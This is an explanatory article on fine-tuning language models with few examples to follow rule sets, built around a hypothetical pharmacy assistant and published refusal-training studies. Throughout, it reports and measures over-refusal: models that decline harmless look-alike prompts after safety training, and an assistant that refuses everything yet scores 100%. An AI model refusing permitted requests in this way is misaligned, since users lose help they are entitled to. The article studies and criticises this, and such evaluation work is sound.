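# Training a language model to follow fixed rules with a few hundred examples: how many are needed, and how tests overstate the result

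## What is trained and what is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on a small body of text chosen for a purpose. It is often used to make a model follow a rule set, which is a fixed list of rules for its behaviour. For example, a bank may want an assistant that never gives investment advice, and a school may want one that never writes a pupil's essay. Developers usually train the model on example conversations in which the assistant obeys the rules, and a few hundred of these can be enough. Suppose a developer writes 300 such conversations, trains a model on them, tests it and gets a score of 95%. What does that score show?

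Training raises the probability of the words in the example replies. The test counts rule violations in replies the model writes itself, so the result also depends on which prompts were chosen and who or what judges the replies. Raising the probability of the example replies does not guarantee an equal improvement in the test result.

### A pharmacy's assistant

In a hypothetical example, a pharmacy wants an assistant for its website's chat window and writes six rules for it to follow.

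| | Rule | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every reply ends with the line "Pharmacist on duty: 555-0142". | A program can check it |
| 2 | No reply contains the words "cure", "guaranteed" or "risk-free". | A program can check it |
| 3 | The assistant declines to recommend a dose, or a change of dose, of a prescription medicine. | Refusal |
| 4 | The assistant declines to reveal anything about another person's prescriptions. | Refusal |
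| 5 | The assistant does not present a guess as a fact, or claim to have checked something that it has not checked. | Conduct |
| 6 | The assistant does not grant or promise anything that only staff may decide, such as a refund or an early refill. | Conduct |

The developer writes 360 conversations, 60 for each rule, and randomly sets aside ten per rule for testing. That leaves 300 for training, or 50 per rule. After training, the model breaks a rule in three of its 60 test replies, which gives the 95% compliance rate.

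In one of the 50 training pairs for rule 3, a customer writes, "My doctor put me on 10 mg of lisinopril and I feel dizzy. Can I take half a tablet until Monday?" The target response is "I can't advise on changing the dose of a prescription medicine. Please speak to our pharmacist before you take less than your doctor prescribed, and mention the dizziness. Pharmacist on duty: 555-0142".

The pair was meant for rule 3, but like every other pair in the set, it also demonstrates rule 1, so the set contains 300 demonstrations of the closing line and 50 of the dosing rule. Rule 2 is harder to demonstrate because it forbids certain words, and a response can only leave them out. The developer therefore writes prompts that invite the forbidden words ("Is this cream guaranteed to work?") and answers them without using any.

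### What the training does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce each target response token by token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given all the tokens before it. A training step starts from the prompt. This includes any system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, which often contain the rules themselves; the pharmacy's system prompt merely names the shop. The model then goes through the target response. At each position it has the prompt and the correct response so far, and it assigns probabilities to the candidates for the next token. The lower the probability it gave to the token that the developer actually wrote, the larger the penalty. The average penalty is the loss:

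$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\ln q_{i,t}(\theta)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training pairs (300 for the pharmacy), $T_i$ is the length of the $i$-th target response in tokens, and $T$ is the total length of all the target responses. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, are $\theta$. With those weights, $q_{i,t}(\theta)$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the $i$-th response, given the prompt and the earlier tokens of that response, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The loss on a single token is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, 0.69 if the probability was 0.5, and 4.6 if it was 0.01. The training program calculates which way to move each weight to lower the loss on a small batch of pairs, moves all the weights slightly in that direction, and goes on to the next batch.

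The model reads the prompt, but only response tokens count toward the loss. Roitman explains in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) that the program labels every prompt token with −100, a value that the loss calculation skips. For conversations of several turns, *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) counted the tokens of every assistant turn and skipped those of every user turn. Counting every response token and no prompt token is a convention. The loss in *CODEBLOCK* (2026) can include or exclude each response token, and ordinary SFT is the case that includes them all. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) proposes adjustable weights for prompt and response tokens in place of the conventional 0 and 1.

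An epoch is one full pass over the training data, and small datasets usually get several. Roitman recommends two or three epochs for large datasets and up to five for curated sets of fewer than 10,000 examples, and warns that overtraining leads the model to memorise the format. With 32 conversations per batch, the pharmacy's data give ten weight updates per epoch, so five epochs give only fifty.

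The six rules are not in the formula. If the model would have refused the dizzy customer correctly but in different words, the loss still penalises the difference. It also gives the "can't" in the target response the same weight as the "the" a few tokens later. Training conditions are also easier than those in use. During training, the model always continues from the developer's text, but when it replies to a customer, it continues from its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes.

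Updating every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and small projects often use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheaper method that Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). Most of a model's weights sit in large matrices. LoRA leaves such a matrix, $W_0$, as it is and adds a correction made from two thin ones:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, and $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns. The rank $r$ is small, typically between 8 and 64, and the constant $\alpha$ scales the correction. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, training starts from the unaltered model. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, the developer trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. After training, the developer can permanently add the correction to $W_0$, so the model runs as fast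 as before. LoRA restricts how the weights can change, but it uses the same loss and the same 300 target responses as full fine-tuning.

### Three kinds of rule

Rules 1 and 2 are the easiest to mark. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a test from 25 types of instruction that a simple program can verify, such as word counts, required and forbidden words, a reply in a given data format, and a set closing phrase. They contrast these with a request for a "funny tone", which has no clear standard. In one of their examples, the reply ends with the required postscript but sets it in bold, so a plain text comparison fails because of the formatting marks. They therefore compute both a strict score and a loose one. The loose score repeats the check with formatting marks, the first line or the last line removed. This can wrongly pass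 a reply that is too long, because removing a line shortens it.

Much of the literature divides rules into two kinds. *IFDECORATOR* (2025) separates hard constraints, which a script can check with a yes or no, from soft ones, which need human judgement. *VerIF* (2025) uses code to check hard constraints and a language model to check soft ones. *AGENTIF* (2025) adds an intermediate method, in which a language model extracts the relevant content and code then checks it.

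Refusal rules deserve separate treatment because the grader has to classify the request as well as the reply. For rule 3, the grader must decide whether the customer was asking for dosing advice, and only then whether the assistant gave any. The model can fail by answering a request it should refuse, or by refusing a harmless one that looks similar, as when a customer asks which strengths of a tablet the shop stocks and the assistant refuses to discuss doses. This second fault, called over-refusal, breaks none of the six rules.

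A grader may not be able to tell from the reply alone whether the assistant followed rules 5 and 6. "Your parcel left this morning" is honest only if the assistant looked the parcel up, so the grader needs a record of what the assistant did. Rule 6 depends on where the staff's authority begins. Two careful readers could mark "I'm sure they'll refund you" differently, because it is not quite a promise.

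### How replies become a score

The developer measures compliance on a fixed set of prompts, called the question set or test battery, so that two models, or one model before and after training, are tested on the same questions. Rhodes and Singer's *BMMS* (2026), a method for testing a model against any written rulebook, uses four prompts for each rule: a direct request, a scenario that contains the request, a borderline case, and a prompt that pressures the model.

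An automated grader then decides whether each reply complied. A short program is enough to check rules 1 and 2. For the other rules, developers commonly use a language model, called a judge. The judge in Rhodes and Singer's method receives the rule, the prompt and the reply, and returns one of four verdicts: compliant, marginal, violation or not applicable.

The compliance rate is the share of test responses that break none of the rules that apply to them. For $M$ responses and $K$ rules,

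$$C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\prod_{k=1}^{K}\left(1 - a_{jk}v_{jk}\right)$$

where $a_{jk}$ is 1 if rule $k$ applies to response $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $v_{jk}$ is 1 if the response breaks that rule and 0 otherwise. A single violation makes the product zero, and the whole response counts as a failure. Whether a rule applies can be a question of its own. *AGENTIF* splits a conditional rule into a yes-or-no question about the condition and a requirement to check if the answer is yes.

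A developer could instead report the share of individual rule checks that the model passed, which is higher. If a model passes each of six rules 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it passes all six only 74% of the time. Zhou and colleagues report both figures. An overall rate also doesn't show which rules the model broke. The pharmacy's three bad replies might each break a different rule, or all three might break rule 4, which would mean the assistant gave away somebody's prescriptions in three of the ten conversations written to test that rule. An unweighted rate counts such a breach the same as a missing phone number. Rhodes and Singer weight their rules by severity, at 5.0 for obligations worded with "must" or "shall" and 1.5 for those with "should".

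None of these adjustments detects over-refusal. An assistant that answered every message with "I can't help with that" and the pharmacist's number would break none of the six rules and score 100%. In Rhodes and Singer's scheme, the judge marks a declined prompt as not applicable and the score excludes it, so over-refusal does not lower the model's score there either. To detect it, the developer needs to test the assistant on harmless prompts and separately count how many it refuses.

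Research on refusals uses "compliance" differently, to mean doing what the user asked. Glass and Miron (2026) label training examples in this sense in *CompOrca*. The reply to the dizzy customer follows rule 3 but would be noncompliant by their definition.

### New prompts from the same source

The model never trained on the pharmacy's 60 test conversations. One of the prompts for rule 3 might be: "I'm on 20 mg of atorvastatin. Can I skip tonight and take two tomorrow?" The medicine, the number and the wording all differ from the training pair above, but it is the same sort of prompt, a single short message that names a prescription drug and asks outright about changing the dose. The same person wrote both prompts, with the same idea of what customers ask, and a random split put one in the training data and the other in the test.

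This makes the pharmacy's test an in-distribution test, meaning that its prompts come from the same source as the training examples, even though no prompt is repeated. The name comes from statistics, where the source is modeled as a probability distribution $P$ over possible prompts, and the training and test prompts are treated as independent draws from it. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the standard arrangement in language research for decades. Researchers split the available data at random and required only that the two parts be different.

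The score of 95% then estimates the chance that the model's reply to a prompt drawn from $P$ breaks no applicable rule. If the grader marked correctly, 57 passes out of 60 give a 95% confidence interval of about 86% to 98% for that chance. Real customers' prompts come from a different distribution, so the developer has no direct estimate of how often the model follows the rules for them. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) discusses how in-distribution scores can mislead about performance on other distributions.

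An out-of-distribution (OOD) test uses prompts that differ from the training examples in a stated way, such as task, format, length or setting. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), for example, a system prompt forbids the model from answering questions about the Harry Potter books, and the in-distribution prompts ask which book a passage of 10 to 64 words comes from. One OOD version uses passages of 128 words, and another rephrases the request. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026), a survey, counts a test as OOD when its material looks like the training data on the surface but differs substantially in source, task format, language or style.

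The developer has to say how a test differs from the training data. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard observe in *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026) that how training and test data are divided determines which form of generalisation the test measures. For the pharmacy, the dosing question could come in the ninth message of a conversation about a late parcel, in a request to draft a leaflet for the waiting room, or in Polish. Rule 3 forbids the same advice in all of these cases, but an assistant that declines in Polish may still put a dose in the leaflet.

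## How compliance rises with the number of examples

Most of the evidence on how many examples a model needs is about refusing harmful requests. The pharmacy's rules 3 and 4 are the closest to this behaviour. Researchers train copies of the same model on different numbers of examples and test each copy with the same prompts. Compliance tends to rise steeply at first and then level off, but where it levels off depends on much more than the number of examples.

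### A few hundred examples among 20,000

In 2023 many openly released models had learned to follow instructions without learning to refuse harmful ones. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how much safety data it takes to change that. They started from 20,000 general instructions with replies and added 100, 300, 500, 1,000, 1,500 or 2,000 safety examples. These began as questions that hired testers had written to draw harmful answers out of a model. A commercial model, GPT-3.5-turbo, turned each question into an instruction and wrote a safe reply, usually a refusal. "How do I break into a house?" became "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house." The researchers then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B with LoRA for four epochs. (The number in such names is the model's size in billions of weights.)

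The test used five sets of 40 to 178 harmful prompts, and a separate model scored how harmful each reply was. Replies became less harmful once the training data included 100 safety examples, only one in 200 of the total, and much less harmful with 500 to 1,000. The results were similar for all three models, and their general ability barely changed. For example, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, without safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

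These results are average harm scores, not compliance rates, so they don't show how often the model still breaks the rule. An average can halve because half the harmful replies disappeared or because all of them became milder.

Adding safety examples also made the models refuse more harmless prompts. Bianchi's team tested them on 50 prompts from an early version of XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts that Paul Röttger and colleagues wrote to resemble harmful ones. Some contain a word with two meanings ("shoot a photo"), a figure of speech ("kill time") or a harmless target ("kill weeds"). The rest ask about discrimination where either the group or the discrimination is nonsense. With 2,000 safety examples, LLaMA 7B was overly cautious in response to more than half of the 50. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the training set had too few harmless prompts of this sort. The pharmacy runs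 the same risk if it trains on 50 refusals of messages about prescription drugs and no ordinary answers to such messages.

In tests, models trained on the testers' original questions obeyed harmful instructions more often than models trained on the reworded instructions. Models trained on an equal mix of the two did about as well as those trained on instructions alone. The same 500 examples can therefore have more or less effect depending on whether their wording resembles that of the test. Wording also affected a model that had seen no safety examples, which gave safe replies to questions beginning "Do you think that" but followed instructions to argue for the same hateful claims.

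### Ten examples against a thousand

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested far smaller sets in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. They fine-tuned s1.1-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using three public datasets of about 1,000 examples each. DirectRefusal pairs a short, fixed line of reasoning with a refusal. The examples in STAR-1 contain reasoning based on a written safety policy, and those in R1-ACT begin with an assessment of whether the request is harmful. For each dataset, the researchers trained one model on the whole set and another on ten examples from it.

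The safety figure below is the average share of safe replies on three sets of harmful prompts, as judged mainly by Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the tested model did not refuse.

| Training data | Examples | Average safety | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 38.3% | 100.0% |
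| DirectRefusal | 10 | 89.3% | 51.8% |
| DirectRefusal | 1,000 | 99.5% | 49.8% |
| STAR-1 | 10 | 98.2% | 30.2% |
| STAR-1 | 1,000 | 98.4% | 49.2% |
| R1-ACT | 10 | 88.4% | 43.8% |
| R1-ACT | 959 | 98.4% | 81.2% |

Ten examples produced most of the gain in safety each time. Xie and colleagues take this as a sign that training activates an ability the model already has, an explanation the next section examines. But the percentages understate how useful the other 990 examples were. Going from ten examples to 1,000 cut unsafe replies from 10.7% to 0.5% with DirectRefusal and from 11.6% to 1.6% with R1-ACT. STAR-1 was the only case where the extra examples made almost no difference. These figures are averages over three prompt sets. On one of them, StrongREJECT, the model trained on ten R1-ACT examples still gave unsafe replies to a quarter of the prompts. Xie and colleagues give no range for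 different draws of ten examples, so another ten might have done noticeably better or worse.

The last column also shows that all three ten-example models refused about half of the harmless prompts or more. The ten R1-ACT examples were all harmful requests. In the full dataset, the reasoning can also conclude that a request is not harmful, and the share of harmless prompts not refused rose from 43.8% to 81.2%. Adding 990 more DirectRefusal examples brought no such gain, and the researchers found that these models repeated stock phrases from the training data, such as "I should not answer this question".

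Replies to a fourth set of 1,000 harmful prompts, BeaverTails, went to a different grader, beaver-dam-7b. It rated 40.0% of the full R1-ACT model's replies harmful, though the same model had scored 98.4% on the other three sets. Because both the prompts and the grader changed, the figures don't show which caused the gap (a later section covers grader errors). More examples sometimes led to worse results on this test. The share of replies rated harmful rose from 28.8% with ten R1-ACT examples to 40.0% with the full set, and from 3.1% to 17.1% for STAR-1.

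The added examples also damaged the model's reasoning, the study's main subject. A safety test would have shown only the improvement in safety. When the researchers trained on 100, 300 and 600 DirectRefusal examples, reasoning accuracy fell from 56.6% to 16.4% as the number grew. The paper also gives 29.0% for 600 examples, so it is unclear which count produced the lowest figure, but the downward trend is clear enough. On four standard tests of reasoning and knowledge, the base model averaged 57.8% and the model trained on all 1,000 examples averaged 18.5%.

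In one of their runs, a model trained on the full DirectRefusal dataset scored 38.3% on safety, the same as the base model. The run used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the original weights at low precision, with 15 epochs and a learning rate of 0.00001. (The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights.) The same settings gave 98.7% when the researchers had the base model reword each example before training.

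This result is striking but needs to be replicated, because the QLoRA model matched the base model to the decimal on each of the three safety sets while its scores on some other tests changed. The low learning rate may have left refusals unchanged, or something may have gone wrong in the run or the reporting. If the result is right, the same dataset gave 99.5% or 38.3% depending on the training method.

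### Choosing the examples

If ten examples can do so much, a few well-chosen ones might work better than a large collection. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff* on two reasoning models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They trained a small classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity how likely it was to refuse. On many harmful prompts, the estimate stayed high while the model reasoned, then dropped sharply just before it answered. From a training set of 40,000 examples, they picked the 700 with the largest drops.

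Before training, between 19% and 38% of harmful prompts drew a harmful reply, depending on the model and the test. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced this to between 1% and 2.5%, and training on the chosen 700 reduced it to between 3% and 6%. The small set achieved most of the reduction with under 2% of the data, but two to six times as many attacks succeeded as after training on the full set. That failure rate may be acceptable for a shop assistant, but it may be too high for a rule that protects medical records.

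It is hard to tell how much of this result comes from how the 700 examples were chosen, because Yin and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include 700 examples drawn at random. They did compare their method with two other filters, which kept about 5,600 and 21,600 examples. The 700 examples may also have made the models refuse too much, which the main comparison can't show because it includes no harmless prompts.

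Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features*, built a set of 2,400 examples. They chose the first 1,200 using a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable subject such as fraud or biological weapons. They kept the features that were active more often on harmful prompts than on ordinary ones, then picked the prompts that covered the most new features per word.

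The other 1,200 are near-misses, meaning harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones. One language model rewrote harmless prompts to sound more dangerous until a safety classifier flagged them, while a second model checked that they were still harmless. The replies, written in a further step, answer the harmless part and decline or warn about the rest.

They compared this set with three larger public datasets and with random samples of 2,400 from each. The model in the table is LLaMA 3.1 8B, which they had first trained on general instructions. The third column is an average over four safety benchmarks, and the fourth is an average over five over-refusal benchmarks.

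| Training data | Examples | Harmful prompts handled safely | Harmless prompts not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIDENT-Edge, random sample | 2,400 | 97.7% | 48.0% |
| TRIDENT-Edge, all | 19,000 | 98.0% | 50.8% |
| TRIDENT-Core, random sample | 2,400 | 96.9% | 52.2% |
| TRIDENT-Core, all | 26,000 | 97.5% | 49.3% |
| WildJailbreak, random sample | 2,400 | 82.3% | 63.2% |
| WildJailbreak, all | 262,000 | 89.3% | 71.5% |
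| Chosen set, half near-misses | 2,400 | 95.6% | 72.3% |

On harmful prompts, a random 2,400 examples from either TRIDENT dataset did nearly as well as the whole dataset, so that part of the result doesn't require carefully chosen examples. This makes it matter more that the 700-example study had no random sample for comparison. Using all 262,000 WildJailbreak examples, however, improved both figures by seven or eight points over the random sample.

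The model was slightly less safe when trained on the chosen set than with the TRIDENT samples, but it did better on harmless prompts. When Li and colleagues trained it on 2,400 harmful prompts chosen by the same method and no near-misses, it handled 97.9% of harmful prompts safely but refused more than half of the harmless ones. With 2,400 near-misses and no harmful prompts, it refused only 18% of harmless prompts but handled only 72.6% of harmful ones safely. Replacing half of the harmful training prompts with near-misses lowered safety by about two points and improved results on harmless requests by 29 points.

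Selecting examples did help in a separate comparison with lighter training. A model trained on 1,200 examples from TRIDENT-Core gave unsafe replies to 10.0% of one benchmark's jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's refusals. The rate was 19.7% with 1,200 randomly chosen examples. The difference was much smaller on the same benchmark's plain harmful requests, at 2.2% against 3.5%.

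The same paper reports an experiment that varied the number of training examples in small steps. When training used only harmful prompts, 2.75% of replies to 2,000 validation prompts were unsafe after 600 examples (55 replies), 1.00% after 1,000 (20) and 0.70% after 1,800 (14). The drop between 600 and 1,000 examples is substantial, but the difference of six replies between 1,000 and 1,800 could be chance. Over-refusal stayed between 11% and 13% throughout. Adding 1,200 near-misses to 1,200 harmful prompts cut over-refusal from 12.0% to 1.4%, while unsafe replies rose only from 0.85% to 1.10%.

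Those validation prompts came from the same sources as the training data. On the five outside benchmarks, a LLaMA model trained on the final set refused between 10.5% and 51.9% of harmless prompts. The training settings also differed, so the new prompts may not explain the whole gap, but the 1.4% validation figure did not predict the outside results.

### Checkable instructions

Small sets have done less well at making models follow precise instructions. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) compared five ways of selecting 10% of a general instruction dataset. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on two such datasets, giving four comparisons between selected and full data. One of their tests was Zhou and colleagues' IFEval, which uses instructions that a program can check.

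In all four comparisons, models trained on the full dataset scored higher than those trained on any selected subset. Llama trained on Alpaca-GPT4 scored 48.8% with the full dataset and 42.4% with the best 10% subset. Mistral scored 41.7% and 38.4% on the same data. But a language model that compared the replies for general quality preferred those from the models trained on subsets, so a developer relying on that judge would have concluded that less data was better.

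Han and Huang infer that instruction following depends more on the amount and coverage of the data than the other abilities they tested do. Their subsets contained thousands of general examples, so the result does not directly contradict the findings on refusals. The pharmacy's case is also different, because IFEval's constraints change from prompt to prompt, whereas the pharmacy's closing line is always the same and appears in all 300 training replies. A model could plausibly learn that one line from far fewer examples than it needs to obey any length limit a customer might ask for. But the result is a good reason not to assume that the number of examples needed for refusals will also be enough for formatting rules.

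### What a count depends on

Some models change more readily than others. After identical training on 2,400 examples, the LLaMA model in the study by Li and colleagues gave unsafe replies to 12.5% of the jailbreak prompts in one benchmark, and Qwen3.5-9B to 26.2%. In *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs*, Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues (2025) used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. With 2,000 examples they reduced the success rate of jailbreaks by 10% to 30%, and the result depended strongly on the model's size and family. Their four models had already had safety training, unlike the early LLaMA models. A developer who reads that 500 examples were enough should check what that model could do before training.

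The learning rate and the number of passes matter as well. With eight conversations per batch instead of 32, the pharmacy's five epochs would give 190 weight updates instead of 50. Li and colleagues tried 108 combinations of learning rate, epochs and batch size on a single set of 1,200 examples before choosing one for their selection experiments. With those settings, the lighter training mentioned above, the random 1,200 TRIDENT-Core examples left 19.7% of replies to one set of jailbreaks unsafe. In their main comparison, a random 2,400 from the same dataset, with a learning rate ten times higher, left 2.5%. Both the number of examples and the settings changed, so these results don't show how much each contributed. An example count is therefore hard to use without the training settings.

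When there are several rules, the total number of examples is also a poor guide to how well each rule is covered. Only 50 of the pharmacy's examples demonstrate the dosing rule, and those may be less varied than that number suggests. If 45 of them are about halving a tablet, the model has seen very little about doubling a dose or stopping a medicine. To find out whether 50 is enough, a developer can train on 10, 25 and 50 examples of the rule, keeping everything else the same, and plot violations of that rule separately. Training twice at each size, on different random draws, would show how much of the curve is due to chance.

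The effect of the examples also depends on the other data in the training mix. Bianchi and colleagues added at most 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary ones, and their models kept their general abilities. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the safety datasets alone, and their models' reasoning collapsed. The two studies' models and methods differ too much for a clean comparison, but adding ordinary conversations to the pharmacy's 300 examples would at least show the model some replies that aren't refusals.

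Near-misses show the model more precisely where a rule stops applying, which refusals alone can't do. For rule 3, a near-miss might be a question about what "twice daily" means on a label, with a plain answer as the target reply. Near-misses have the clearest effect on over-refusal of anything in these studies.

### Two controls

Suppose the pharmacy's model scores 95% after training. To find out what the 300 examples contributed, the developer needs to compare that score with others, and two comparisons are especially informative.

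The first comparison is with the untrained model, given the rules in its system prompt. Testing it without the rules would be unfair. It has never been given the pharmacist's number, so it would break rule 1 in every reply and score 0% however well it handled private prescriptions. With all six rules in the prompt, it has the same information as the developer who wrote the examples. If it then scores 60%, training has added a good deal, but if it scores 94%, the developer could have had almost the same result by writing a paragraph. In that case the developer could no longer credit the examples with the high compliance, though training might still be worthwhile because it saves sending the rules with every conversation.

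The developer should test both models on the same prompts, use the same grader, and report the results for each rule separately. On a test as small as the pharmacy's 60 prompts, scores of 95% and 90% differ by only three replies, too few to tell which model is better.

For the second control, the developer trains a neutral model by fine-tuning the same original model, with the same settings, on 300 ordinary conversations of similar length whose replies demonstrate none of the rules. Any fine-tuning can change how a model writes and how often it refuses. For instance, training on any short replies may shorten the model's own replies, giving it fewer chances to promise a refund or use a forbidden word. Compliance with rules 2 and 6 would then improve for a reason unrelated to the rules. The neutral model would show the same improvement, so any further improvement in the model trained on the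 rule examples is better evidence that the content of those examples mattered.

Bianchi and colleagues had something close to this second control, a LLaMA model trained only on the 20,000 general examples. When they read its first 50 replies to one set of malicious instructions, 44 were unsafe, so fine-tuning alone very probably doesn't explain the safety of their other models. The control is imperfect because they trained the other models on safety examples in addition to all the general ones, but adding 100 or 500 examples to 20,000 hardly changes the amount of training.

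A developer should run both controls. The system prompt shows whether training was necessary, and the neutral fine-tune shows whether the training worked because of the rules in the examples.

### Counts by task

The number of examples needed differs between kinds of rule. Ten examples were enough to make one model refuse most harmful requests. About a thousand improved its judgement of harmless requests, but only with some datasets. On checkable instructions, training on thousands of selected examples worked less well than training on the full data. None of these studies trained a model to follow a rule of conduct like the pharmacy's rule 5, which forbids presenting guesses as facts, so they give little basis for estimating how many examples such a rule would need.

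| Task | Examples | Model | Test | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmful instructions | 500 to 1,000, added to 20,000 general ones | LLaMA 7B | Five sets of harmful prompts | Large drop in average harm score | Bianchi and colleagues |
| Answer harmless look-alikes | 2,000 safety examples, added to 20,000 general ones | LLaMA 7B | 50 XSTest prompts | Exaggerated caution on more than half | Bianchi and colleagues |
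| Refuse harmful requests | 10 | s1.1-7B | Three safety benchmarks | 88.4% to 98.2% safe; 38.3% before training | Xie and colleagues |
| Refuse harmful requests | 959 to 1,000 | s1.1-7B | Three safety benchmarks | 98.4% to 99.5% safe | Xie and colleagues |
| Refuse harmful requests | 700, chosen from 40,000 | Two reasoning models, 7B and 8B | Two safety benchmarks | 3% to 6% of attacks succeed; 1% to 2.5% with all 40,000 | Yin and colleagues |
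| Refuse harmful requests and answer near-misses | 2,400, half of them near-misses | LLaMA 3.1 8B | Four safety and five over-refusal benchmarks | 95.6% safe; 72.3% of harmless prompts not refused | Li and colleagues |
| Resist jailbreaks, with preference training | 2,000 | Four Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models | Jailbreak prompts | Attack success reduced by 10% to 30% | Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues |
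| Follow checkable instructions | 10% of a general dataset, several thousand | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | IFEval | Worse than the full dataset in all four comparisons | Han and Huang |

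## Why so few examples can be enough

Before fine-tuning, developers pretrain a language model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. That text includes messages from pharmacists who decline to give advice by email and from shops that always end with a phone number. A pretrained model can therefore already write a refusal or a closing line. But it rarely does so when a customer needs one, because it continues a text in whatever way is likely, and on a web page one question often follows another. The usual explanation is that fine-tuning makes an existing behaviour the default and adds little to what the model can do.

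Suppose a pretrained model opens 5% of its replies to dosing questions with a refusal, and the developer wants 95%. The model computes a score for each candidate token and converts the scores into probabilities. Adding 5.9 to the score of the refusal's first token is enough to reach 95%, if the model already continues sensibly from there. Teaching a model to write refusals from scratch would require changing the scores of almost every token in the reply.

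This idea became widely known through *LIMA* (2023), which describes a model fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Its superficial alignment hypothesis is that a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. Judges tended to prefer the model's replies to those of Alpaca 65B, which had 52 times as much training data. The model did less well at recognising what to refuse. It replied safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent, and failed more often when the intent was implicit.

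### Training without the instructions

If pretraining supplies the ability, fine-tuning should work even when the examples leave out much of what the model is supposed to learn. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed the instructions from a training set and trained models on the replies alone. Hewitt expected the result to be nonsense, because nothing in the data showed which request each reply answered. But in more than 40% of comparisons, a language-model judge rated these models' replies above those of models trained on the same data with the instructions included. Equally good models would score 50%, and the pretrained models scored below 10%.

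The pretrained models already assigned a higher probability to a suitable reply than to a good reply to a different request. But they assigned an even higher probability to other kinds of text, such as further questions. Training on replies lowered the probability of that other text.

Hewitt's team also trained models on one narrow task each: writing Python snippets, school maths, poems, recipes or chess games. Every task except chess produced models that roughly followed general instructions. When asked for a tiramisu recipe, the model trained on school maths usually wrote a normal-looking one.

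In the last experiment they didn't train the model at all. They wrote a program of about 20 lines that adjusts the pretrained model's probabilities as it writes:

$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\,p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

Here $w$ is a candidate for the next token, $x$ is the text so far, and $Z(x)$ rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The program's three rules make ending the reply steadily more likely over the first 250 tokens, make a short list of tokens (including "I" and some formatting marks) less likely everywhere, and make any token less likely once the reply has used it. The judge preferred Llama-2-7B with this program to Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on LIMA's examples about 24% of the time. That is well short of equal, but none of the rules refers to what the user asked. Hewitt and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning learns these particular rules. Their experiment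 shows only that some very simple change can be enough.

### Refusals without the requests

Following requests in general is different from refusing particular ones. An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested refusals in a similar way. They took 1,000 replies from a general dataset, added 100, 200 or 500 refusals from the data of Bianchi and colleagues, and trained models on the replies alone. For comparison, they trained other models on the same replies with their prompts. The table gives the average refusal rate on four sets of unsafe prompts when the general replies came from LIMA.

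| Model | Trained on | No refusals | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Replies only | 38% | 56% | 72% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompts and replies | 26% | 72% | 80% | 77% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Replies only | 24% | 47% | 40% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Prompts and replies | 41% | 71% | 74% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | Replies only | 24% | 60% | 45% | 41% |
| Mistral 7B | Prompts and replies | 25% | 68% | 74% | 69% |

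With the prompts included, 100 refusals produced most of the gain in all three models. When trained on the replies alone, Llama's refusal rate still reached 85%, although its fine-tuning data contained no harmful requests. The other replies-only results are uneven, and Mistral refused less often with 500 refusals than with 100, so individual figures may be unreliable. The smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, refused only about a quarter of the time when trained on replies alone, however many refusals the researchers added. It had seen 2 trillion tokens in pretraining, compared with 8 trillion for Gemma 2 9B. This fits the idea that the ability comes from pretraining, though the two models also differ in size.

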